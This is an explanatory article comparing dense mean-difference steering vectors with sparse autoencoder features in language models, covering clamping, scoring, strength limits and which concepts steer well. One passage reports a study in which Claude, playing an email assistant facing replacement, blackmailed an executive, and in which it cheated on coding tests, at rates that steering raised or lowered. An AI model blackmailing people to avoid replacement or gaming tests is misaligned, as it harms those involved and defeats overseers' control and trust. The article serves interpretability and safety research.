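# Why some concepts can be steered with dense directions and others need sparse features

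## Two ways to steer a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each next word. The weights and the prompt stay the same. A researcher chooses a direction in the model's internal space, pushes the activations along it, and examines the output.

Researchers get most of their directions from averaging or from sparse autoencoders. In averaging, they run the model on texts that show a concept and on texts that don't, then subtract the second group's mean activation from the first's. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to break activations into features from a large dictionary. To steer with an SAE, researchers pick a feature from the dictionary and turn it up.

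In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used averaging to steer sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. They told Llama 2 7B, a chat model from Meta, that people should eat only dessert at every meal, and asked what it thought. The model called this a great idea when they added the averaged vector, but declined to recommend the diet and brought up sugar and fat when they subtracted it.

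The best-known demonstration of steering towards a single landmark used an SAE feature instead. In 2024, Anthropic put *Golden Gate Claude* online for 24 hours. It was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the developers had turned up one feature that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

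Concepts differ in breadth, the range of texts and behaviours they cover. Sycophancy, which can affect an answer about anything, is broader than the Golden Gate Bridge, which is one object. Early evidence only partly fits the idea that broad concepts need averages and narrow ones need features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the research behind the bridge demonstration, tested averaged vectors on seven concepts that SAE features could already steer. The averaged vectors did about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement. They failed for secrecy, code errors, self-improving AI, methamphetamine production and sycophancy, even though sycophancy is broad.

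That probably doesn't contradict the dessert example, though it seems to, because Templeton and colleagues built each vector from only a handful of examples and judged the results by eye, whereas Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that, with more data, averaging might match or beat features. Still, a sycophancy feature did steer Claude, so the explanation can't simply be that each type of concept needs its own method.

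### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. Each layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and in Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 numbers per token. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) stresses that the stream gives a direct path from input to output. This makes it a convenient place to intervene, because whatever a researcher adds at a middle layer stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The results are the logits, raw scores that a softmax function converts into probabilities for the next token.

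Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. If "joy" is a direction, moving the residual stream along it should make the output more joyful. The hypothesis has plenty of support but also known exceptions, and steering experiments are one of the main ways to test it.

Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store more features than they have dimensions by using these slightly overlapping directions. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) describes one symptom, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Because the directions overlap,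 steering along one also moves the activation a little along its neighbours.

### The mean-difference vector

Call the texts that show the concept $P$ and the texts that do not $N$, and let $x$ stand for the residual stream at a chosen layer. The mean-difference vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

and steering with it means replacing $x$ by $x + \alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ is the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the concept. Papers also call this method difference-in-means, DiffMean or Contrastive Activation Addition. It remains a standard method: Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use the same formula on models as recent as Qwen3.5-9B.

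The formula is simple, so most of the skill is in choosing the contrast set, the texts on the two sides. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the other answer, and they recorded the activation at that letter. Everything the two versions share cancels in the subtraction. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used less closely matched texts, 72 on each side. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive responses and worked the concept into them. The model under test produced the negative responses by answering independently drawn instructions as it normally would. The resulting vector presumably also picks up some of the difference in style between the two models.

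A persistent worry about mean-difference vectors is that any systematic difference between the two sets of examples ends up in $v$, intended or not. Hiramatsu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a "happiness" vector made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. They built a vector for "unsafe" responses themselves, found components in it related to rejecting requests, and changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way by removing only those components.

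Researchers also have to decide which token positions to steer. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, a 2026 study of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, added it only to the latest token at each step of generation, which worked better in that study than steering every position.

### Sparse autoencoders and what "sparse" refers to

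An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations, one for each entry in the dictionary, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $z_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ fires, and it is zero or positive because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which the feature contributes to the residual stream when it fires. Training penalises the SAE for rebuilding $x$ badly and for using many features at once.

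Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The part of an activation that the reconstruction misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is called the reconstruction error, and it is still substantial.

The word "sparse" describes the list $z(x)$, in which nearly every entry is zero on any given token, not the decoder direction $d_i$. A decoder direction is an ordinary vector with as many non-zero coordinates as any other, so the Golden Gate direction is spread across the residual stream's dimensions just as widely as a sycophancy vector is. Calling the mean-difference vector "dense" is informative only when that vector is written in terms of SAE features, because it involves a great many of them.

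A feature's firing frequency is the share of tokens or texts on which it is active. Its crowding is how close its decoder direction $d_f$ lies to those of other features in the dictionary. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) computes crowding by finding the $K$ other decoder directions with the highest absolute cosine similarity to $d_f$ and averaging those similarities. A value near 0 means that even the closest directions are nearly orthogonal to $d_f$, and a value near 1 means that the feature has near-duplicates.

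### Clamping is a push along a fixed direction

In Anthropic's bridge demonstration, Templeton and colleagues used a procedure they call clamping. They encoded the activation, overwrote one feature's value with a chosen number, decoded the result, and added back the reconstruction error so that nothing else changed. This is equivalent to adding a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the activation, though this isn't obvious from the procedure.

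Before the intervention the activation is exactly its reconstruction plus the error:

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i + e$$

Clamping feature $f$ to the value $a$ replaces one term of the sum, $z_f(x)\,d_f$, with $a\,d_f$. The bias, the other features and the error are all as before. Subtracting the old activation from the new one leaves

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \big(a - z_f(x)\big)\, d_f$$

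So clamping also pushes the model's activations along one fixed direction. It differs from plain addition only in the size of the push, which depends on how active the feature already was. On most tokens the feature is inactive, and clamping it to $a$ is the same as adding $a\,d_f$. If the feature is already active at $a$, clamping changes nothing.

How much this matters depends on $a$. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate feature to ten times its highest observed value on the SAE's training data. For any activation within that observed range, the push is nearly constant, between nine and ten times the maximum. When $a$ is near the feature's natural maximum, the input matters more, because the push is large on unrelated text and close to zero on text that is already about the bridge.

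Clamping a feature to zero removes it wherever it appears and leaves every other token unchanged, whereas subtracting a constant vector changes every token. A feature can also be clamped below zero, although the encoder never produces negative values. Clamping a "code error" feature to three times its maximum made Claude invent an error message for a correct Python function. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum made Claude predict the output that a buggy function would have given without the bug.

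Many studies add a multiple of the decoder direction, $x + \lambda d_f$, instead of clamping the feature, as *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) does. It is unsettled which method steers better. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which tried to reproduce the bridge demonstration with an open model and a different landmark, found that clamping got more of the concept into the text than adding did, without reducing fluency. It also notes that AxBench found the opposite on Gemma models.

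### A mean-difference vector written in SAE features

If clamping a feature and adding a mean-difference vector are both pushes along fixed directions, the natural next step is to ask how the directions are related. Take the equation for $x$ above and average it over the positive texts, then over the negative texts. The decoder is linear, so the average of the sums is the sum of the averages. Subtract, and the bias cancels:

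$$v = \sum_i \big(\bar{z}_i^{\,P} - \bar{z}_i^{\,N}\big)\, d_i \;+\; \big(\bar{e}^{\,P} - \bar{e}^{\,N}\big)$$

Here $\bar{z}_i^{\,P}$ is the mean activation of feature $i$ on the positive texts, $\bar{z}_i^{\,N}$ is its mean on the negative texts, and $\bar{e}$ is the mean reconstruction error on each side. A mean-difference vector is a weighted sum of all the decoder directions, plus the difference in mean reconstruction error between the two sides. Each weight is the difference in that feature's mean activation between the two sides. The identity is exact, but dropping the error term makes it an approximation, which gets worse the more the mean errors differ between the two sides.

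Feeding $v$ into the SAE does not reveal which features make it up. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a vector for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B. The strongest feature was number 4888, with an activation of 95.04, but the same feature was also strongest, at 89.06, when they fed in a vector of zeros. The steering vector is so much shorter than a normal activation that the encoder's bias dominates the result. Rescaling the vector does not help, because the subtraction has removed components that are present in every normal activation and that the bias is meant to offset.

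The encoder also cannot output negative numbers, and the true weights are often negative. Among the features that fired on either side of Mayne and colleagues' contrast set, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative prompts. Much of a corrigibility vector's effect may therefore come from suppressing features. Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations on each side first and then subtracting, as the identity requires.

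Some recent methods fall between steering with a single feature and steering with the full mean-difference vector. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) ranks features by the difference in their mean activation and builds a direction from the top few, which is expected to change fewer unrelated attributes than the full vector would. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) also builds a vector as a weighted sum of decoder directions, but chooses the weights to bring the features' firing rates closer to those on a target set of texts. For Gemma 2 9B, the sum included 100 features.

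The disagreement over dense directions and sparse features is then about whether to keep the other terms in the sum. Dropping them might make steering more precise if they are accidents of the contrast set, but it might remove most of the intended effect if the concept consists of many features acting together. A large dictionary can divide one broad concept into several narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. Results from Templeton and colleagues hint that the other terms matter. They usually had to clamp features well outside their observed range to get interesting effects, and they suspect this is because a feature normally fires with related ones, while clamping changes it alone.

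### How researchers score steering

Steerability is how reliably a push along a direction produces the intended change in output. Studies measure it in several ways, and these measures can give conflicting results for the same vector.

The easiest measure of steering is the change in the probability of an answer. Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B 50 held-out multiple-choice questions and recorded the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. For corrigibility, steering with a multiplier of 1 raised this probability from 0.57 to 0.83, and a multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, positive steering lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60. But when GPT-4 rated free-form answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed, the steering vectors worked in the intended direction for all seven behaviours, including sycophancy. The multiple-choice results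 alone would have missed the sycophancy vector's effect. Sycophancy steering has improved multiple-choice results in other models. Hundia and colleagues chose the layer and strength on separate validation questions and raised sycophancy accuracy on Gemma 2 9B from 0.54 to 0.78. Llama 3.1 8B had little room to improve, since it started at 0.86, and its best layer reached 0.88.

A second measure uses logits. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) takes the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that doesn't, averages this difference over a dataset at several steering strengths, and fits a straight line. The slope is the steerability score. A steep positive slope means that the behaviour increases sharply with steering strength, and a negative slope means that steering reduces it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering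 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same slope, with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. It also reports the fraction of individual prompts that steering moves the wrong way, which is useful because a good average slope can hide many such prompts.

Neither measure says whether the model can still write. For that, most studies now hand longer outputs to a judge, usually another language model. AxBench asks the judge for three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: whether the response contains the concept, whether it addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

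$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

which punishes imbalance. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A response that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" forty times gets no credit for its enthusiasm. (SAE features came out behind mean-difference vectors on this benchmark, a result that others have since disputed.)

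### Why too strong a push ruins the text

The judge's fluency rating matters because every steering method breaks the model if the strength is high enough. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved what happens in the limit. The model normalises the residual stream before computing logits, so only the direction of the final vector counts, up to a fixed scale. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha v$ dwarfs everything else in the sum, and the logits approach

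$$\mathrm{LN}(v)\,W^{\top}$$

where LN is the normalisation and $W$ the final projection to words. The prompt has dropped out of the formula. Whatever the user asked, the model gives the same distribution over next tokens, namely the one that the steering direction produces when it goes straight through the final projection. With a very strong "joy" vector, the likeliest tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". How far a direction favours the right words under this projection is its output alignment.

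The proof holds for any non-zero direction, so it also covers clamped features. Templeton and colleagues saw the effect in practice when they clamped features to a hundred times their maximum activation and Claude began repeating a single token indefinitely.

Below that extreme, steering has fairly regular effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which each concept is a set of words, and found that the probability of most words rises, peaks and then falls as the strength increases. Words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it, which leaves a range of strengths where the concept stands out and the model still has a variety of words to choose from. They also showed that at strengths near zero, the model's prediction error on ordinary text (its cross-entropy) grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength roughly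 quadruples the added error. They acknowledge that their assumptions are unrealistic, but experiments on real models showed the same rise and fall in word probabilities and the same U-shaped error curve.

The range of usable steering strengths can be small. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, the best push was about half the size of a typical activation at that layer, and values that worked across prompts were hard to find. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steered text, compared with about 88 for text from a model given instructions in its prompt. Researchers therefore use a rule to set the strength. The sycophancy study on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 excluded strengths at which more than 10% of answers were neither sycophantic nor the opposite, which is a sign of degraded output. AxBench tries a range of strengths on half of its test instructions and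 scores the best one on the other half.

The right strength also varies with the concept. Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B towards seven types of question, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. The output lost fluency at smaller strengths for causes and evidence than for the other types. Using the same strength for every concept will barely steer the model towards some concepts and produce gibberish for others.

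## The view that the kind of concept decides

On one view, steering works on some concepts and fails on others because the concepts differ in kind. A disposition such as agreeableness or pessimism changes how a model answers almost any question, so adding the same vector at every token suits it. Knowledge has to come up at the right moment. To answer as Marie Curie, a model needs facts about radium in one sentence and about Warsaw in another, and a constant vector doesn't indicate which are relevant.

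Averaging also seems to favour dispositions. When a researcher averages over hundreds of texts on unrelated subjects, anything peculiar to one subject mostly averages out, leaving what the positive texts have in common. For pessimism, that is the concept itself, assuming it keeps roughly the same direction across contexts. Texts in the voice of Marie Curie have less in common, perhaps her name, her manner and a general association with science. On this view, a mean-difference vector should capture her way of talking much better than her knowledge.

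### Fifty behaviours on one model

Bas and Novak (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They computed mean-difference vectors for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit the opposite or something neutral, then combined each prompt with 20 questions to get 200 examples. They computed the vector from the activations at layer 15 and added it back at the same layer. For comparison, they told the model in its prompt whom to be or how to behave. GPT-4.1 then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the responses showed the behaviour.

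| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | deception, power seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better than prompting for traits and misalignment, and much worse for archetypes and public figures. Llama scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted, so it clearly has enough knowledge to play them, but the steering vector doesn't make it use that knowledge. Style cues, the fifth category, showed no clear pattern. Steering worked for double spacing but often made capitalisation worse.

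Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions and can't inject propositions. They suggest that traits are probably dense directions in the residual stream, whereas public figures depend on sparse pieces of knowledge that a vector can't activate unless the context has already done so. This is their interpretation of the scores, which they didn't test. The study compares steering with prompting but doesn't include SAEs, so it can't show whether a sparse feature would have done better on Marie Curie.

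Steering also made the answers less relevant. Averaged over all the trials, their relevance score was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. A model that ignores the question and acts wildly extraverted can still get a high extraversion score, and Bas and Novak acknowledge that their judge may reward caricature. (The coherence scores in the previous section come from a version of this study circulated as *What Can We Actually Steer?*)

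A bigger problem is that Bas and Novak rank the categories differently elsewhere in the paper. When they varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner, and public figures still came last.

The two rankings probably differ because they reflect different steering strengths. A peak is the best score at any strength, and Bas and Novak don't state the strength used for the category averages. This explanation would undermine their conclusion about archetypes. If personality traits average 90.8 and archetypes peak higher than personality traits, then archetypes at their best strength must score above 90.8, which beats prompting. The archetypes' score of 67.1 would then come from a poor choice of strength. Alternatively, the two sets of runs may not be comparable,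 because the sweep also varied the number of examples used to make each vector. Either way, the poor result for public figures is the only part of the contrast that appears in both rankings.

### Emotions as directions

Anthropic's work on emotions gives better evidence for the half of the view that concerns dispositions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and told it never to name the emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, then over all the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result is a mean-difference vector that contrasts one emotion with the others, with some confounds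 removed.

These vectors had large effects in situations very unlike the stories. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation size raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to 0%. On coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted "desperate" at 10% strength and about 70% when they added it.

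The vectors also changed the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector on the words describing an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model harsher.

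This is roughly what one would expect if a disposition is a single direction that applies everywhere. The effects also can't come only from emotional vocabulary, because in one transcript the "desperate" vector led the model to cheat with no visible sign of desperation.

However, a mean-difference calculation returns a direction whatever goes into it, so finding 171 of them proves little by itself. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged these vectors over each story in an independent replication that covered 12 of the emotions. Even these crude averages ranked a story with the right emotion above one with another emotion 84–88% of the time. The ability to read an emotion off the activations could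 therefore come largely from which words occur together. The comparison does not cover the steering results.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the method they used for emotions could extract many other kinds of concept, and they explicitly decline to claim that emotions are represented more strongly than other concepts. They didn't test landmarks or public figures, so their results can't show that dispositions are easier to steer than those are.

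The same is true of a much larger set of dense directions. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as intellectual honesty and overclaiming, using 1,000 synthetic stories for each side of a pair. They steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and scored the results much as AxBench does. At the best layer and strength for each model, the average scores were between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2, which is decent for so many concepts with no individual tuning. But they chose the concepts for relevance to AI safety, and most of them are traits, values or habits of reasoning.

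### Why a broad concept might need many features

Feature splitting may explain the difference. SAE training penalises using many features at once, and more specialised features can reduce that penalty. Instead of one feature for anger and another for customer complaints, which would both fire on an angry complaint, the dictionary can have one feature for angry complaints, another for angry political speech and so on. Each text then needs fewer features, but no single feature covers anger in general.

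The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a broad concept consists of 20 features in equal measure, and that their decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_{20}$ have length 1 and are all orthogonal. The direction for the whole concept is their sum $s$, which has length $\sqrt{20}$. The cosine similarity between one feature and the whole concept is

$$\cos(d_1, s) = \frac{d_1 \cdot s}{\|d_1\|\,\|s\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.22$$

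Clamping feature 1 so that the activation moves by one unit moves it only 0.22 units along the concept. The other component, 0.97 units long, exaggerates this one slice at the expense of the other 19. A push about 4.5 times as large would move the activation a full unit along the concept, but the unwanted component would grow in proportion and the text would likely degrade sooner. With an angry-complaints feature, the model would probably start complaining about deliveries well before it became angry in general.

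This problem doesn't arise when a landmark has its own feature, because the cosine between the feature and the concept is close to 1, so nearly all of the push is in the concept's direction.

Real dictionaries differ from this idealized case, mostly in ways that make a single feature more similar to the concept. If every pair of the 20 directions has a cosine of 0.2 instead of 0, the similarity between one feature and the sum rises to 0.49. If the features are orthogonal but one has five times the weight of each of the others, its similarity with the concept is 0.75. A dominant feature like this could explain why Templeton and colleagues were able to steer Claude with a single sycophancy feature.

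Feature splitting explains why a single feature should fail on a broad concept, but not why averaging should fail on a narrow one. If a landmark has its own feature, then subtracting the average activation on well-matched texts without the landmark from the average on texts with it should give a direction very close to that feature's, and both methods should work. Averaging should fail only if something else goes wrong, such as the two sets of texts differing in other ways too, which is a problem with the texts rather than a property of the concept.

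Impersonating a public figure is quite different from mentioning a landmark. Golden Gate Claude only had to keep bringing up the bridge. Bas and Novak asked for an impersonation, which combines a profession, a way of speaking, a personality and a biography. They describe public figures as the most complex of their five categories, and playing Marie Curie could easily involve as many features as anger does. Their result is therefore little evidence of whether a mean-difference vector could make a model talk about Marie Curie.

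### Adding the neighbouring features back

If splitting limits SAE steering on broad concepts, then finding and adding the missing pieces should help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) tested this on three tasks: making text more positive, making it less toxic, and getting a model to answer from a passage that contradicts what it has memorised.

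Existing methods rank features by how differently they behave on the two sides of a contrast set and build a vector from the top $k$. Liu and colleagues showed that this ranking is unreliable. They kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100. They also found low-ranked features whose directions were close to that of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate the two sides. They attribute this to splitting, in which one fragment of a concept fires strongly on the contrast set and ranks high, while a similar fragment happens to fire less.

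Their remedy still uses $k$ features. Starting from the top of the ranking, it selects a core feature, adds the features in the top $2k$ whose decoder directions are closest to it, and repeats this until the set is full. Each neighbour's contribution shrinks in proportion to its distance from the core features.

Adding the neighbours helped in nearly every case, usually by a point or two. On Gemma 3 12B, it improved 11 of 12 combinations of task and ranking method. The largest gain was on Llama 2 7B, where the share of non-toxic outputs rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. That figure is somewhat suspect, because the same ranking method on the same task got abnormally high scores at larger values of $k$ by making the model produce meaningless text. In a separate test, replacing the neighbours with random features, or using ten times as many top-ranked features, scored roughly two to six points lower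 than using the neighbours, so the improvement depends on which features are added and not only on how many.

It's less clear that the neighbours are fragments of the same concept. For a feature that responds to strong anger, the method plausibly found two features for profanity and negative emotion. But their cosines with the anger feature were only about 0.2, below the 0.24 that Liu and colleagues use as the limit of what chance would produce. A feature for medical test results had a cosine of 0.44 with a neighbour for punctuation marks. Closeness between decoder directions appears to be a poor sign of shared meaning, at least in this dictionary.

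Liu and colleagues also tested a plain mean-difference vector, and their SAE methods beat it on five of the six task and model combinations where they tried it. For positive sentiment on Llama 2 7B, the mean-difference vector scored 44.95 and the best set of SAE features scored 66.94. Sentiment is a very broad concept, and the SAE vectors combine a hundred or more features, so the result fits the idea that broad concepts need many features. It is also evidence against the idea that a broad concept needs a direction found by averaging.

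### A better extraction method changes the ranking

Bas and Novak took every vector from layer 15, but they think different behaviours are probably represented at different depths. If so, some of their failures may have occurred because they didn't find the right vector. Results on a benchmark of 512 concepts suggest that this problem is widespread.

The benchmark has five classes of about 100 concepts each: moods, personas, experts in academic fields, people who love a particular place, and people who fear a particular thing. To build a vector, researchers ask the model what it thinks of general statements such as "Life is what you make of it", and start half the prompts with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". They compare the activations with and without the instruction, usually at one fixed token near the end of the prompt. GPT-4o then judges the steered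 model's answers to five questions per concept, and the score is the share that pass.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, changed how the vector is extracted. Attention is how a token draws on earlier tokens. At each layer, they read the activation from whichever of the last four tokens attended most to the instruction. They also weighted each prompt containing the instruction by how much attention the instruction received, instead of counting all such prompts equally. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 94.8%, compared with 49.3% for the previous best method.

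The second change doesn't apply to a plain mean difference, so the full method trains a predictor and takes the direction that its predictions are most sensitive to, which is still one dense direction per layer. The table compares this method with mean-difference vectors, first from the usual token and then from the token that attention selects.

| Class of concept | Mean difference, usual token | Mean difference, selected token | Full method |
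|---|---|---|---|
| Moods | 97.1% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Personas | 48.9% | 60.2% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 43.1% | 61.0% | 96.5% |
| Love of a place | 15.4% | 77.3% | 95.6% |
| Fears | 5.9% | 75.6% | 91.5% |
| All classes | 42.1% | 74.4% | 94.8% |

How well a kind of concept can be steered depends heavily on which token the activations are read from. In the first column, moods are almost perfectly steerable and attitudes to one particular thing hardly at all, which seems to support the view that the kind of concept decides. But selecting a better token raises the score for fears from 5.9% to 75.6% with the same formula and prompts. The order can even reverse. When Davarmanesh and colleagues read every activation from the fourth token from the end, plain mean-difference vectors scored 72.5% on fears and 53.9% on moods. Anyone who had tested only that token would have concluded that averaging suits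 specific fears but not general moods.

The kind of concept may still matter somewhat. With plain averaging, moods stay about 20 points ahead of every other class even when the token is chosen better. The full method closes that gap on the 8B model, but it isn't reliably better on larger ones. On Llama 3.1 70B, weighting the examples by attention lowered the overall score from 83.0% to 72.5%, and the weighted version caught up only when Davarmanesh and colleagues tripled the data.

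The 93.6% for personas seems to contradict Bas and Novak most directly, because that class includes Albert Einstein, Elon Musk and Aristotle, but the scoring is much more lenient. For each question, Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the best result across several steering strengths, and they did not deduct separately for incoherent text. Many of the answers are also very short. Asked to describe its work to a five-year-old in 20 words or less, the model steered towards Einstein called the child "mein young friend" and compared the world to a big puzzle. The answer imitates Einstein's accent but contains no physics, as Bas and Novak would expect from a vector that changes style without supplying facts.

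## The view that the model's output must be able to read the direction

A steering vector changes what a model writes only if it changes the logits. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) therefore explains steering success by whether the model holds the concept in a form that the final projection to words can use, not by how broad the concept is. If Billa is right, a researcher can find out before steering whether a mean-difference vector will work and at which layer, and when an SAE might be worth trying instead.

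### The logit lens and what it misses

Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a researcher can take the stream at any layer, skip the remaining layers, and apply the final normalisation and projection. This method is called the logit lens, and the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", applying it at layer 20 gives the word the model would produce if layer 20 were its last.

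Billa turns the lens into a score. Take $N$ prompts, each with one correct next token $t_i$, and let $x_\ell^{(i)}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for prompt $i$. The linear accuracy is the share of prompts on which the lens ranks the correct token first:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_w \big(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell^{(i)})\,W^{\top}\big)_w = t_i\right]$$

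Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so random guessing would score practically zero.

A model may have the information at a layer where the lens fails. To detect it, Billa trains a small neural network $f$ for each layer that adds a correction before the frozen projection, making the logits $\mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))\,W^{\top}$. The gap between the network's accuracy and the linear accuracy is meant to show how much information the layer contains that the projection alone can't yet decode.

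Billa measured both accuracies on five sets of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. Linear accuracy was zero on all five up to layer 15 of 26, then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The small network did much better at much earlier layers. It completed 91% of the sequences correctly at layer 5, and it reached 100% on geography, where the lens never exceeded 28%. But a trained network can learn to do part of the task itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the model has already computed the answer.

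### Three regimes

The two accuracies define three cases, which Billa calls regimes.

| The concept is | Logit lens | Small network | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | fails | fails | no steering method works |
| present but not output-aligned | fails | succeeds | a mean difference fails, but SAE features might work |
| output-aligned | succeeds | succeeds | a mean difference works |

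The reasoning behind the table is that the projection is roughly additive. Write $C(x)$ for $\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W^{\top}$. Then

$$C(x + v) \approx C(x) + C(v)$$

and steering with $v$ adds whatever logits $v$ would produce on its own. If $C(v)$ favours the target word, steering makes that word more likely. This is the output alignment that, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, determines the output when the push is extremely strong. Billa assumes that it also governs ordinary pushes, which requires the layers between the intervention and the output to leave $v$ more or less alone. That is plausible at layer 24 of 26 but much less so at layer 13.

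According to Billa, a direction that can tell two groups of prompts apart won't necessarily steer the model. A standard linear classifier was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains more generally that a direction can predict a concept through something correlated with it. But the 93% is less impressive than it looks because prompts with the target answer were rare. If the classifier was sorting the same groups that Billa used for steering, always answering "no" would have scored between 88% and 99%.

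### Twenty-four pairs of answers

Billa picked one answer, such as "Spanish", and computed the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts with that answer and on prompts with other answers. Billa then added this vector to the activations on the prompts with other answers, and measured steerability as the resulting increase in the probability of the picked answer.

Within each set of prompts, steering worked better at layers with higher linear accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.87 on Gemma. Choosing the layer with the highest linear accuracy, excluding the last layer, gave the best or almost the best result on all five sets. But always steering at the second-to-last layer, which doesn't require the lens, did nearly as well. It gave the same result on three sets, and 92% and 79% of the best result on the other two.

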